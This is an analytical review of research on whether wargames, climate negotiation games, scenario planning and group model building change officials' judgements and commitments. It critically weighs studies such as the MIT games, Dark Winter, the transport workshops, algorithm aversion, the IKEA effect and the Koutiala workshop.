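The officers liked the game. Before playing, 40 per cent of the 35 players ranked activities such as wargames among their three preferred ways of learning, and afterwards 77 per cent did. The figure barely changed among the 63 people who did not play, though only 27 of them answered the second survey. Liking a method is different from learning from it, and Rosen and Kerr point to a study of a Harvard physics class in which students thought they had learned less from an active lesson when tests showed that they had learned more. Participants can evidently misjudge how much an exercise taught them, which is a reason to discount the MIT players' accounts of practical value, whether favourable or unfavourable.

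The officers ranked the debriefing as the least useful part of the game, but most specialists in teaching with games think the learning happens there. Rosen and Kerr leave open which of them is right. If the specialists are, organisers who run out of time and cut the last hour lose the part where participants learn.

### Did playing change how people judged a crisis?

Critics of the MIT games, many of whom had never played one, worried that a game would narrow people's thinking, so that an official who had gamed a revolt in Iran might respond to a real one by repeating whatever his team had done. But of 73 players who answered, 56 thought that having played would increase the number of options a decision maker saw in a similar crisis.

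To avoid relying on opinion alone, Barringer and Whaley wrote 14 multiple-choice questions about events from the first eight games. Some were about whether an event was likely, and others about what the United States would do. They compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with those of the other respondents, who had all played different games.

The table gives six of the questions, with the answer that matched what had happened, or what the players had concluded, in the game.

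| What happened or what players concluded in the game | Players of that game who chose it | Other respondents who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and American forces both intervene in an Iranian civil war | 0 of 8 | 12 of 60 |
| The Soviet Union and China draw closer for a time after a crisis in Burma | 6 of 14 | 16 of 54 |
| War in Angola sets off a chain reaction across Black Africa | 8 of 8 | 34 of 62 |
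| The United States acts alone for Israel while also going to the United Nations | 5 of 7 | 13 of 56 |
| The United States and China fight a major confrontation in Vietnam | 7 of 8 | 56 of 63 |
| A UN force in a disarming world needs nuclear weapons | 4 of 14 | 26 of 53 |

The two groups gave similar answers to most of the 14 questions. Barringer and Whaley took this to suggest that playing does not restrict people's range of choice in a similar crisis.

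The survey had too few players to reliably detect even a large effect of playing the game. Between 5 and 14 players answered each question, and when four out of eight people give an answer, the true share among people like them could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. If half of the other 60 respondents expected a superpower clash and playing the game raised that share to three-quarters, only a unanimous answer from eight players would stand out clearly from chance. The probability of a unanimous answer would be 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10 per cent, so a survey of this size would miss the effect about nine times out of ten.

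Even so, two of the gaps are large. All eight players of the Angola game expected the war to spread, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Barringer and Whaley put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at 15 per cent, but they appear to have applied their test as if the table of answers were larger than it was. An exact calculation gives about 2 per cent. The gap for Israel is about as unlikely to be chance, if we count only whether people chose what had happened in the game. With 14 questions, chance would produce at least one gap this large about a quarter of the time, but two are harder to dismiss as chance.

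Even if the gaps are real, playing may not have caused them. The centre invited four in ten participants for their expertise on a region, so the Angola game may have included Africa specialists who already expected the war to spread.

The Iranian game is evidence against the idea that living through an event makes it seem more likely. None of the eight people who watched both superpowers intervene in the game was readier than others to expect such an intervention. They may have attributed the intervention in the game to the script. When Barringer and Whaley asked what had been unreal about the games, about half of the respondents named the control team's handling of events.

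The questions were also a poor test of the critics' worry, because they asked people to pick the likeliest outcome from a short list. The critics were worried about which options an official would think of without a list.

### Does a danger feel more urgent?

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) is a much larger study of World Climate, a game in which people represent countries or blocs at United Nations climate talks. It surveyed more than two thousand players, from schoolchildren to executives, in 39 sessions across eight countries.

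A session lasts one and a half to three hours. Each delegation reads a two-page briefing, negotiates with the others and makes a pledge on emissions. The facilitator enters the pledges in a climate model, which immediately shows the expected warming by 2100. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always misses the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C. Players are often surprised by how little their pledges achieve. They ask why, then negotiate again.

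Their answers changed in the direction the designers hoped. The share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33 to 50 per cent, and the share who knew that people are the main cause of climate change rose from 74 to 85 per cent. Feelings of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations and the intention to act by 0.28, both small effects by the usual convention. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as those who supported it. This is encouraging because it suggests that players were not just becoming surer of what they already thought, as many at MIT seem to have done.

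People whose sense of urgency grew also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but growth in knowledge was not linked to stronger intentions. This fits Perla and McGrady's view that games work on the emotions. The link between urgency and intention is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rated both on the same form at the same time, and someone in an earnest mood will give higher ratings to both. Two of the four questions about intention asked whether people would discuss climate change with friends, family or peers, which is a modest kind of action.

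The study had no comparison group. Participants completed the second survey between a few minutes and several days after the game, and only 42 per cent returned two usable forms that the researchers could match. People the game did not interest may have been the most likely to skip the second form. Members of the project team also ran 29 of the 39 sessions, so some players were in effect rating the game for the people who had run it. A fairer trial would give a second group a three-hour lecture with the same briefing and model, and would question both groups a year later.

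### When one future seems too likely

An exercise that makes a danger feel real can also make it seem more probable than it is. In June 2001, former governors, senior health and security officials and the former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, spent two days responding to an imagined smallpox attack in a game called Dark Winter. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, which made the outbreak almost impossible to stop. Perla and McGrady, who otherwise admire the power of such games, think the rate was too high. Nunn later told Congress that the players had been "desperate" and that the country was unprepared. The country may well have been unprepared, but the players were desperate partly because of the infection rate the designers had chosen. According to Perla and McGrady, organisers of other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to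 different germs.

The designers of Dark Winter knew that a low rate might give players false assurance and a high one might frighten them too much. Perla and McGrady suggest that the designers could have kept the emotion with fewer deaths, for example by making the victims pregnant women, or by showing players one or two cases and leaving the rest to their imagination. That would have corrected the epidemiology but not changed how likely the players thought an attack was, since they would still have spent two days in a simulated one. Perla and McGrady want games to focus on consequences rather than probabilities, because leaders too easily use a low probability as an excuse to do nothing. But an official who has to divide a budget between smallpox, floods and failing power stations needs to consider both the consequences and the probability of each.

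A story can never be more probable than any one of its parts. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, then the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. Yet people often judge a detailed story more likely than a bare one, because the details help them to picture it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and scenario writers add the kind of detail that causes it.

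Professionals feel this pull too. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. The experts included company owners, freight executives and government planners. A few days beforehand, they said which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region and divided 100 points per person among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. The experts then answered the original questions again.

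The researchers asked experts what the agency should do, not what would be best if the scenario came true, yet the experts' advice moved towards the scenario. At an ocean port, the case for which the researchers published the details, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements. When an investment had looked useful in an expert's scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. When it had looked wasteful, 69 per cent went against it, compared with 53 per cent overall. A project team had written the scenarios, so the experts' attachment to their own work cannot explain the shift.

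The design is weak here because the researchers classed an investment as useful or wasteful by the points the same experts had given it that morning. A freight executive who had convinced himself that a new rail line was worthwhile would have raised both its score and his final opinion of it. The study also had no control group, and some people will change their answers when asked twice. But random changes should not line up with the scenario, and a lottery had assigned the scenarios, so experts had not picked the future they already believed in.

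Experts who had been completely sure beforehand changed only 36 per cent of their judgements after one scenario, while the others changed about 70 per cent. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that confident people discount a scenario that contradicts them. The difference may also come from the way confidence was measured, since someone already at the top of the scale cannot become any surer.

### Working with several futures

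The usual remedy is to give people several scenarios that contradict one another. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, suggested that this might help because one bias offsets another. People are generally overconfident, and when asked for a range that will probably contain the true figure, they make it too narrow. A manager might forecast a market share of between 18 and 22 per cent. If she then works through a detailed story about a price war and another about a rival's collapse, the conjunction fallacy makes both seem more plausible than they are, and she widens her range to 12 to 28 per cent. In Schoemaker's experiments, MBA students did widen their ranges after working with scenarios.

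Schoemaker's result has not held up well. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, had psychology undergraduates forecast figures such as the world population and Chicago's murder rate several decades ahead. According to Phadnis and colleagues, students who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group, the opposite of what Schoemaker found. The results may differ because Schoemaker's study had no control group, or because his students were forecasting business matters they knew something about.

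The transport workshops tested the idea on people who make such decisions for a living. After lunch the groups watched the videos of all the scenarios together, heard each group explain its choices and looked for investments that would be useful in most futures and wasteful in none. Then they answered the questions a third time. At the port, their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 means certainty. At a state transport department, the spread of confidence was also statistically unchanged.

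The experts had still changed more than half of their individual judgements at the state department and about 70 per cent at the port, but gains in confidence about some investments cancelled out losses about others. At the state department the share of judgements in favour of building fell from 80 to 73 per cent. A designer can learn little from an average about whether scenarios make planners less sure of themselves, because a planner ought to become less sure about some things and surer about others.

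Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, tried to reproduce Schoemaker's effect in a similar experiment and failed. They count the transport workshops as another failure and doubt that scenario planning works through the conjunction fallacy. The workshops test that only loosely, because Phadnis and colleagues asked experts how sure they were of a recommendation and never asked for a range. But Derbyshire and colleagues are right that experiments on scenario planning are extremely rare for a field with at least 23 distinct ways of making scenarios.

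A third workshop, at a federal transport agency, produced the most useful result for planners. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing. The least flexible was to commit money to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside funds and decide later. The experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent after seeing several scenarios, while choices of the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. Keeping some money uncommitted makes sense if an official cannot tell which future is coming.

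That is a real change in advice, but it rests on 27 people, and the questionnaire identified the more flexible options. After a day of hearing that the future is uncertain, a person can guess which answer is expected. Half of the choices were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was so poor that it needed money at once, whatever the future held. None of the experts was accountable for the recommendations, and the researchers did not test how long the new preferences lasted.

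Studies with students and games are more favourable. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found in an experiment with 252 graduate management students that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain instead of a loss. Students who used scenario planning also rated their own decisions more highly than students who used traditional planning tools did.

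*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) is one of very few studies in this field to measure what people did. Players ran a simulated business over several rounds and had to abandon a strategy that had worked earlier. Those who worked through several scenarios were more likely to switch. The scenarios helped indirectly, by strengthening players' belief in a new strategy, and how much they helped depended on how well the player had been doing. Past success is known to make change harder. Derbyshire and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one saw records of good past performance and the other saw records of bad performance. The group that saw good records was less willing to change course.

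Healey and Hodgkinson's result is the closest thing to evidence that imagining several futures changes what people do and not just what they think. But switching strategy was always the right move in their simulation, so a technique that simply made people more likely to switch would also have scored well. Testing whether scenarios improve judgement would require running the same game with a second group of players for whom the old strategy still worked, and seeing whether the scenarios led them to abandon it.

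## Why people stand by an analysis they helped to make

An official may back a conclusion because the evidence persuaded her or because she helped to reach it. In the second case, she may have learned nothing and still argue for the conclusion at a budget meeting a year later. Organisers want this commitment because officials often have to defend a decision at several such meetings. Most of the relevant controlled experiments used students and paid volunteers, but they help to show which aspects of participation matter.

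### A small say over a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well real American high school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, and more accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

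The first experiment involved 288 people in a university laboratory. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed before they would choose the model. Of those who could not change its forecasts, 47 per cent chose it. Among those who could adjust the forecasts, the share was 71 per cent whether the limit was 10 percentiles or 5, and 68 per cent when it was 2. A change of 2 percentiles is trivial next to an average error of 17.5, and people with that limit used only about two-thirds of it.

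Being allowed to make small adjustments to the model's forecasts made people much more willing to use them. The participants chose the model before they had adjusted anything, so they cannot have been defending their own work. They don't seem to have had a higher opinion of the model either. In both experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its accuracy.

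In a third experiment, people's opinions of the model did change after they had worked with it. The researchers assigned 818 people a method for ten forecasts and then let them choose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30 per cent chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not. Those who could adjust it also trusted the model more, relative to their trust in themselves. But those who could not had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their errors were. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

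The effect also occurs with forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose the forecasts of an ordinary earlier participant from 21 to 41 per cent. An official might likewise accept an expert's estimate of a risk more readily if she could revise it a little. If so, organisers could get some of the benefit of a workshop by sending her a draft and letting her amend the probabilities.

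### Valuing one's own work

People also become attached to things they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, gave some students a flat-packed storage box to assemble and others the same box ready-made, then asked them all to bid for it with real money. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were identical and plain black, so the builders had not adapted them to their own taste. The study had only 52 students, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 cents to 58 cents.

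In the next experiment, students folded paper frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own work. Other students would pay only 5 cents for it, but 27 cents for the work of two experienced folders. Norton and colleagues then asked 14 more students what the average student would pay for the crane they had just folded. Their guesses averaged 21 cents, slightly more than this group's own bids. They seem to have believed that the cranes were good, rather than just being fond of them.

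The attachment depended on having a finished object. Students who built a small Lego set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Students who built a set and then took it apart bid 14 cents more for their own than for their partner's, a difference that could be chance. In the last experiment, people who finished assembling a box bid $1.46 for it, while people whom the researchers stopped two steps short bid 59 cents for theirs. Part of this difference may reflect the lower value of an unfinished box, although finishing it would have taken little effort.

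If the same holds for analysis, a workshop that runs out of time before the group finishes its scenario could lose much of the commitment the work would have created. Norton and colleagues also warn that when several people contribute to one product, each may feel less attached to it. They did not test this, but nearly every scenario workshop is joint work.

### Being heard

Fairness researchers use the word "voice" for a person's chance to state a view before someone else decides. Voice involves much less than building an analysis, but it may still make people more willing to accept the result.

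In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, those who had the opportunity to speak thought the procedure was fairer, whether or not they actually spoke. This resembles what people did with the forecasts, when they wanted the right to make changes and then made small ones. A deputy minister who could speak at a workshop but stays silent may therefore be as satisfied with the process as a colleague who speaks.

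Fair procedures matter most to people who lose by a decision. People usually support a decision more when it goes their way, but, according to *High procedural fairness*, the outcome matters less to them when they consider the procedure fair. This is useful for risk analysis, which often ends with a request that some department give up money. But Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, cite evidence that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on the result itself, while their opinion of the institution depends more on the procedure. A finance director who loses part of her budget after a fair hearing may think well of the organisers and still dislike the cut. She might not fight it, but she is unlikely to campaign for it.

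### The pyjama factory

The best-known field experiment on participation took place in 1947 at the Harwood pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist who advised the company, wanted to know how to change workers' jobs without them resisting. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, retell the experiment and the disputes about it.

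Management changed the jobs and the piece rate (the pay for each item) of four groups. It called 18 pressers into the office, explained that competition made the change necessary and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives who helped to design the new jobs and set the rates. In two smaller groups, of 8 and 7 workers, everyone helped to do this.

Coch and French found that the more the workers had taken part, the sooner they reached the new production targets and the more satisfied they were. The pressers held back output and filed grievances about their pay, and three of the 18 left within 40 days. Later the company reassembled 13 of the pressers for another change of job, this time with full participation, and they soon worked as fast as management wanted.

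Managers and researchers have cited this result for decades, but the comparison was unfair. The psychologist Kurt Lewin, who oversaw research at the factory, had already identified the pressers as an unusually close group. They kept output to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced more. They would probably have resisted any change that management announced. Their later success is better evidence, because the same people experienced both methods. But by then the company had scattered them around the factory for two and a half months, which may have ended the group's influence over its members.

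Managers also told the groups different things. They showed the participating workers two similar garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice what the other sold for in 1947. Desmond and Wilson found no sign of a general fall in prices, and American consumer prices rose by 17 per cent between June 1946 and March 1947. The participating workers may have adapted faster because they had heard a more frightening and probably misleading story.

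The year before, the workers had voted for a union to negotiate their piece rates. A union official said that nobody had told the union about the experiment, and the factory's owner confirmed that there had been no announcement. The unions did know about later repetitions at other Harwood factories and in Norway. Those repetitions attracted much less attention, and Desmond and Wilson suggest this may be because the repetitions were less successful.

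Management had also fixed the aim in advance. Workers could set their own targets as long as output went up, and their pay did not rise to match. Some scenario workshops have the same flaw, because the organisers know in advance which programme they want participants to favour. A minister who notices this can disown the result, whereas the pyjama folders could do little about it.

### Drawing the problem together

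In group model building, managers or officials work with a facilitator to draw a model of what is causing their problem. The method belongs to system dynamics, the study of how causes feed back on one another over time. The usual argument for it, which Akkermans and Vennix (1996) set out in *Clients' Opinions on Group Model-Building*, is that involving people with a stake in a problem leads them to agree on the recommendations and see them as their own, which commits managers to carrying them out.

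The hospital group from the earlier example could use the method to work out why its network keeps failing. The facilitator would first collect ideas from each person separately, through interviews, workbooks or written lists. The group would then agree on the problem, perhaps by looking at a graph of failures over five years, put the suspected causes on a wall and draw arrows between them. A technician might point out that every failure takes staff away from maintenance, which leads to more failures. Someone from finance might answer that failures also frighten the board into paying for new equipment, which reduces later failures. The group would have to argue about which effect is stronger.

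In most projects the modellers then turn the diagram into a set of equations, using the group's estimates where they have no data, and run it as a simulation. The group compares possible remedies and chooses among them. *Reflecting on factors influencing long-lasting organisational effects of group model-building interventions* (2022) calls the shared diagram or simulation a "transitional object", which participants use to update and align their views.

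*Group Model Building*, an early version of Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom's review of the method, covers 81 projects. Typically, 5 to 12 people, most of them line managers, attended two to four workshops. Building a full numerical model seemed to take each person at least 13 to 18 hours.

Even here, participants built less than the name suggests. In about a quarter of the projects, they started from an existing model. The review includes 52 projects in which people other than students worked on a numerical model. Clients are reported to have helped turn the diagram into equations in only 31 of these, and in nine of those the consultants wrote the equations and the clients could suggest changes.

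The reported effects are encouraging. The organisation changed measurably after 33 of the 81 projects, and participants in 21 changed their behaviour in ways that others could in principle observe. But 67 of the projects were case studies, and few studies reported bad results. More than three-quarters relied largely on what clients said, individually or in group discussions. Rouwette and colleagues cite a warning that client and consultant may both play down failures to save face, and clients co-authored 11 of the publications. The published review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), had 107 cases to draw on, but more cases of the same kind cannot remove this bias.

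A manager who spends 18 hours on a problem probably cared about it beforehand, just as officials who join research partnerships may already want change. Rouwette and colleagues mention a comparison of modelling projects at two companies, Badger Meter and Sprague Electric. Its author attributed the difference in implementation to factors such as how serious the problem was and how much room there was for improvement.

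Comparisons with ordinary meetings are less favourable to group model building. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, reviewed at least 45 quantitative studies and found some evidence that the method improves communication and consensus more than traditional facilitation does. They wanted future studies to add more objective measures to the surveys. McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2009), in *Is Group Model Building worthwhile*, compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not. The preliminary results showed "no winners", although members' perceptions differed in some respects.

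*Potential benefits of model use in group model building* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment by the same team, which compared people who drew a causal diagram with people who were given one. Participants played a manager at the Saturday Evening Post, an American magazine, and each held private information that the group needed. Some groups drew a diagram, others received a finished one, and a control group had only the minutes of a meeting. Neither drawing nor receiving a diagram affected participants' understanding, the importance they gave to the critical information or their confidence in their decisions.

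Among the people who drew the diagram, those who understood the problem better also tended to be more confident. It would be useful if drawing a diagram taught people how much they understand, but this is a correlation in an experiment that otherwise found nothing. The experiment is also a weak test of commitment, because nobody had to carry out the decision at the magazine.

Commitment could grow in a group even when nobody's understanding improves. Rouwette, Vennix and Felling connect group model building to the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to act depends on her own attitude, on what she thinks others expect of her and on whether she thinks she can act. A manager who has watched ten colleagues agree on a remedy knows that they expect her to support it, which she would not learn by reading a report on her own.

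### Commitment to a poor analysis

People can become committed to an analysis in any of these ways even if it is wrong. The students who folded paper cranes valued their own amateur work almost as highly as other people valued skilled work, and expected others to agree with them. A group of officials could be just as proud of a scenario that leaves out the most likely danger. This attachment may also help explain why some American cities kept messages that had done worse than their usual ones.

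Support from people who helped to make an analysis is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is good. In an invented example, half of all analyses are sound. Readers endorse 60 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the poor ones. Builders, who like their own work, endorse 90 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the poor ones. The chance that an analysis is sound, given an endorsement, is then

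for readers: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75 per cent;

for builders: 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = about 53 per cent.

People who help build a scenario are much more enthusiastic about it than people who don't, but their endorsement is almost no evidence of its quality. An organiser who wants to know how good the scenario is has to ask people who did not write it.

Involvement can also make the analysis worse. In the last experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who used the model unaltered in the second round had an average error of 18.2 percentiles. Those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles did about as well, with an error of 17.9, but those who could change it freely had an error of 20.3. People who ignored the model did worst, with an error of 24.5.

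There is a good case for giving people a limited say in a model's forecasts. In the second experiment, 47 per cent of people chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, and 71 per cent chose it when they could move them by 10 percentiles. Applying the errors from the last experiment gives an average error of about 21.5 percentiles without a say (0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5) and about 19.8 with one (0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5). The group does better with a say because more of its members use the model.

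That argument works only when the analysis is better than the judgement of the people adjusting it. The researchers could check this for test scores, but nobody can check in advance whether analysts or ministers better understand an unprecedented crisis. Officials may also know things the analysts don't, for example that two agencies refuse to share data, and a tight limit on their changes would then keep out the most useful information available.

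### Would ministers behave like students?

The psychological experiments offered small rewards for small tasks. Online participants in the forecasting study competed for a bonus of 50 cents or a dollar, and the highest average bid from any group for a storage box was $1.46. Norton and colleagues think that people also overvalue expensive things they have worked on, such as their own houses, but did not test this. A minister has more to lose by backing a bad analysis, which should make her more careful, but she also has more to lose by dropping it once she has defended it in public.

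How much a small say in an analysis increases people's willingness to use it depends on how reluctant they were at first. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people take advice from search engines and Netflix every day. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants chose the model until they had seen it make mistakes. A minister who already trusts her analysts may need no say, but one they recently embarrassed may need to be able to adjust their estimates by much more than 2 percentiles.

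Professionals show the same reluctance. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight, and another of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 per cent of whom used algorithms to make predictions. The researchers did not test professional forecasters themselves, but say that doing so would be especially informative.

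The managers in the group model building projects are much more like the people crisis planners want to reach, though the evidence about them is weaker. But they spent 13 hours or more on the work, which few ministers or chief executives would do. Senior people usually leave the building to their staff and come only to the last session. If attachment comes from labour, the staff will feel it much more than the person with the authority to act. If it comes from having a say, an hour may be enough for her, provided the group can still change something in the analysis when she arrives.

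## Scenarios built with officials for public planning

Decision makers are most likely to help build scenarios in public planning, where officials often help write the scenarios they use to plan for drought, floods or new housing. These officials tend to be planning officers and agricultural advisers rather than ministers, and they work with farmers, charities and scientists. If helping to build a scenario leads officials to act on it, their later plans should change.

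### From driving forces to a revised plan

In August 2015, 38 people met for two days in Koutiala, a cotton-growing district of Mali, to write scenarios for farming there in 2030. *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?* (Totin, Butler and colleagues, 2018) describes the process. The organisers belonged to an international research programme on climate change and food security, which had already written scenarios for West Africa with governments and regional organisations. They now wanted district versions to help get climate change into local and national development plans.

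In small groups, the participants first listed whatever could change the district's farming, food supply and living conditions by 2030. They had to consider politics, culture and technology as well as nature, which keeps a discussion from focusing only on rainfall. Then they ranked each force by its influence and uncertainty. Planners consider uncertainty because a powerful but predictable force, such as a growing population, will appear in every story and so cannot distinguish one future from another. Four groups wrote stories around the highest-ranked forces.

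The workshop ended with the stories, but a full planning exercise also tests a draft plan against them. Suppose a farming district has drafted a plan with four measures. Its officials have decided that rainfall and the price of cotton are the most uncertain forces, and have written a story for each combination of the two. They now ask how each measure would fare in each story.

| Measure in the draft | Good rain, high price | Good rain, low price | Poor rain, high price | Poor rain, low price |
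|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans for cotton growers | Pays off | Growers default | Growers default | Growers default |
| Seed for slow-ripening maize | Pays off | Pays off | Crop fails | Crop fails |
| Village grain stores | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off | Pays off |
| Rain forecasts on local radio | Little use | Little use | Pays off | Pays off |

The grain stores are worth having in every future, so the officials would keep them. They might split the seed money between slow-ripening and fast-ripening maize, and make the cotton loans smaller. They should not drop the loans just because three of the four columns look bad. The table gives each future equal space however likely it is, and if good rain and high prices came together in nine years out of ten, the loans could be the best part of the plan.

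A revised plan is also useful to an investigator, who can compare it with the draft, see what changed and then ask why.

### Koutiala a year later

Twelve months after the workshop, Totin and colleagues interviewed 26 of the 38 participants for about 25 minutes each.

| Outcome | Interviewees who reported it (of 26) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New or closer contacts | 24 | A participant and a journalist began putting farming advice on local radio |
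| Learning from other participants | 17 | A farmer heard about a mobile phone service for climate information and now uses it |
| Changed practice | 16 | A farmer now plants faster-ripening varieties when the rains are late |
| A better grasp of how causes interact | 4 | A charity worker no longer blames poor harvests on short rains alone |

All these figures come from the participants' own accounts. The interviewers asked what they were doing differently that could be related to the workshop, a question that encourages people to credit the workshop. Nobody interviewed similar farmers who had not attended. Some participants said they had started recycling household waste, for example, but Totin and colleagues point out that other projects in the district were already promoting this.

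The contacts are the most believable result, because people can easily say whom they have met and whether they still telephone each other. One village chairperson and an agricultural adviser settled a land dispute. But they could have done that after two days together at any meeting, and nothing suggests that writing scenarios brought them together.

Only four interviewees showed a better grasp of how causes interact, and they were the only four with more than a secondary education. Totin and colleagues suggest that schooling may help people think this way, or that others had also improved but could not put it into words. If the second explanation is right, interviews will understate what less educated participants learn.

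The workshop had no visible effect on policy. The closest it came was a district council representative's statement that he now gave priority to spending on climate information for local radio. Totin and colleagues think the organisers may have invited too narrow a group, since the national officials who had joined the West African exercise did not attend this one. That is probably part of the explanation, but the district's own administration was also thinly represented, with only four district officials or planning officers among the 38 participants. The others could change what they did in their own fields and villages, but they had no authority to rewrite a plan.

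Programme staff later used the workshop's results to tell members of the national parliament about the problems farmers faced. Most of the people who built the scenarios had very little power over policy, and those with the most power only learned of the results afterwards.

Totin and colleagues also think that two days was too short. They cite work in Indonesia which concluded that getting climate change into development planning takes five to ten years, and that scenarios are only one part of the effort. The Indonesian organisers then ranked actions with officials at several levels of government, tried them out in pilot areas and took part in the formal planning process. Indonesia is also one of the two places where Oteros-Rozas and colleagues found strong evidence that a scenario project had a long-term impact. How much of any success there was due to the scenarios is hard to know, because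 several years of work with the same officials might have changed their plans anyway.

### What 109 projects reported

Koutiala is a single case, and a larger collection gives a better idea of how often such work changes a decision. *Stakeholder engagement in the co-production of knowledge for environmental decision-making* (Gerlak, Guido and colleagues, 2023) analysed 109 projects in 39 countries. In each project, researchers worked with non-researchers on an environmental subject such as farming, water or wildlife. Each project had its own journal article, published between 2005 and 2020. Government employees took part in 84 per cent of the projects.

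In 65 per cent of cases, the articles reported changes in what people knew or how they saw the problem. They reported better relationships in 30 per cent, and changes in plans, decisions, practices or policies in 24 per cent. The last figure is close to the rate of uptake among Bonargent's research partnerships, but she wanted documents as proof, whereas Gerlak and colleagues had to rely on what the articles reported. They also counted new farming practices, so the Koutiala workshop could have qualified as a success.

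Most of the people these articles describe as partners did not help with the building. They helped with data collection in 95 per cent of the projects, often by filling in a survey, giving an interview or attending a workshop. No more than 30 per cent of the projects included them in any other stage, such as choosing the problem or analysing the results. Thirteen per cent had a co-author from outside a university.

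Gerlak and colleagues compared projects in which researchers consulted outsiders but made the decisions themselves with projects in which the outsiders decided or everyone decided by consensus. Reported changes in plans, decisions or practices were more than twice as common in the second group, and reports of new skills and better relationships were more than three times as common. This is the best evidence in the review that building matters, because it compares people who had some control over the analysis with people who only contributed to it.

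Selection effects could explain some of the gap, though. Researchers who hand over control also presumably believe in doing so, and may look harder for good results. Gerlak and colleagues say that some articles mentioned effects only in passing, based on what the researchers or a few participants thought. One team listed "new understandings" as an effect of a method it had devised. Another, working on climate information for the European renewable energy industry, used web traffic, interviews, a survey and polls. The review counts both as reports of impact.

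Articles from 2015 onwards reported changed plans or decisions less often than earlier ones, 20 per cent compared with 38 per cent. There were only about 24 earlier articles, so the fall may be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence here that researchers have become better at changing decisions as joint work has become more common.

### Scenarios inside government

The European Environment Agency's reviewers thought that scenarios faced particular difficulties in the public sector. Building them is much the same work as in business, but the client can be hard to identify because an environmental plan affects several departments with different aims. Modern government is also compartmentalised, which makes long-term thinking difficult. The reviewers did not expect any method to fix an organisation driven by short-term concerns.

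Officials may not agree on what they have built. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt, whose work the agency's review describes, closely followed a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research that used two crossed axes to define its scenarios. Participants understood the axes in three contradictory ways and never resolved the disagreement, and the project went on to produce several publications that treated the axes differently. So even if people stand by the analysis they helped build, colleagues who have spent months on the same diagram may be committed to different things.

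Scenario studies are still a fairly established part of Dutch policymaking, including national water management and nature conservation, according to PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental nature and spatial planning policy* (2019). A water ministry that expects new scenarios with every plan already has staff and a timetable for using them. Evidence from the American cities that tested their own letters suggests that this kind of routine may matter more than who wrote the scenarios.

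The two-axis method has another drawback for crisis planning. The agency's reviewers cite an argument that it tends to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent with the logic of the grid. In a comparison of 22 scenario studies, only 11 included a sharp break with the past, and none of the studies that relied on computer models did. A review that accompanied a 1999 commission's warning about large terrorist attacks found that all 20 of the American national security studies it covered tended to extend current worries into the future. Groups can avoid the problem by building their scenarios from particular events and trends instead of two main forces, and by adding a few developments that seem not to fit.

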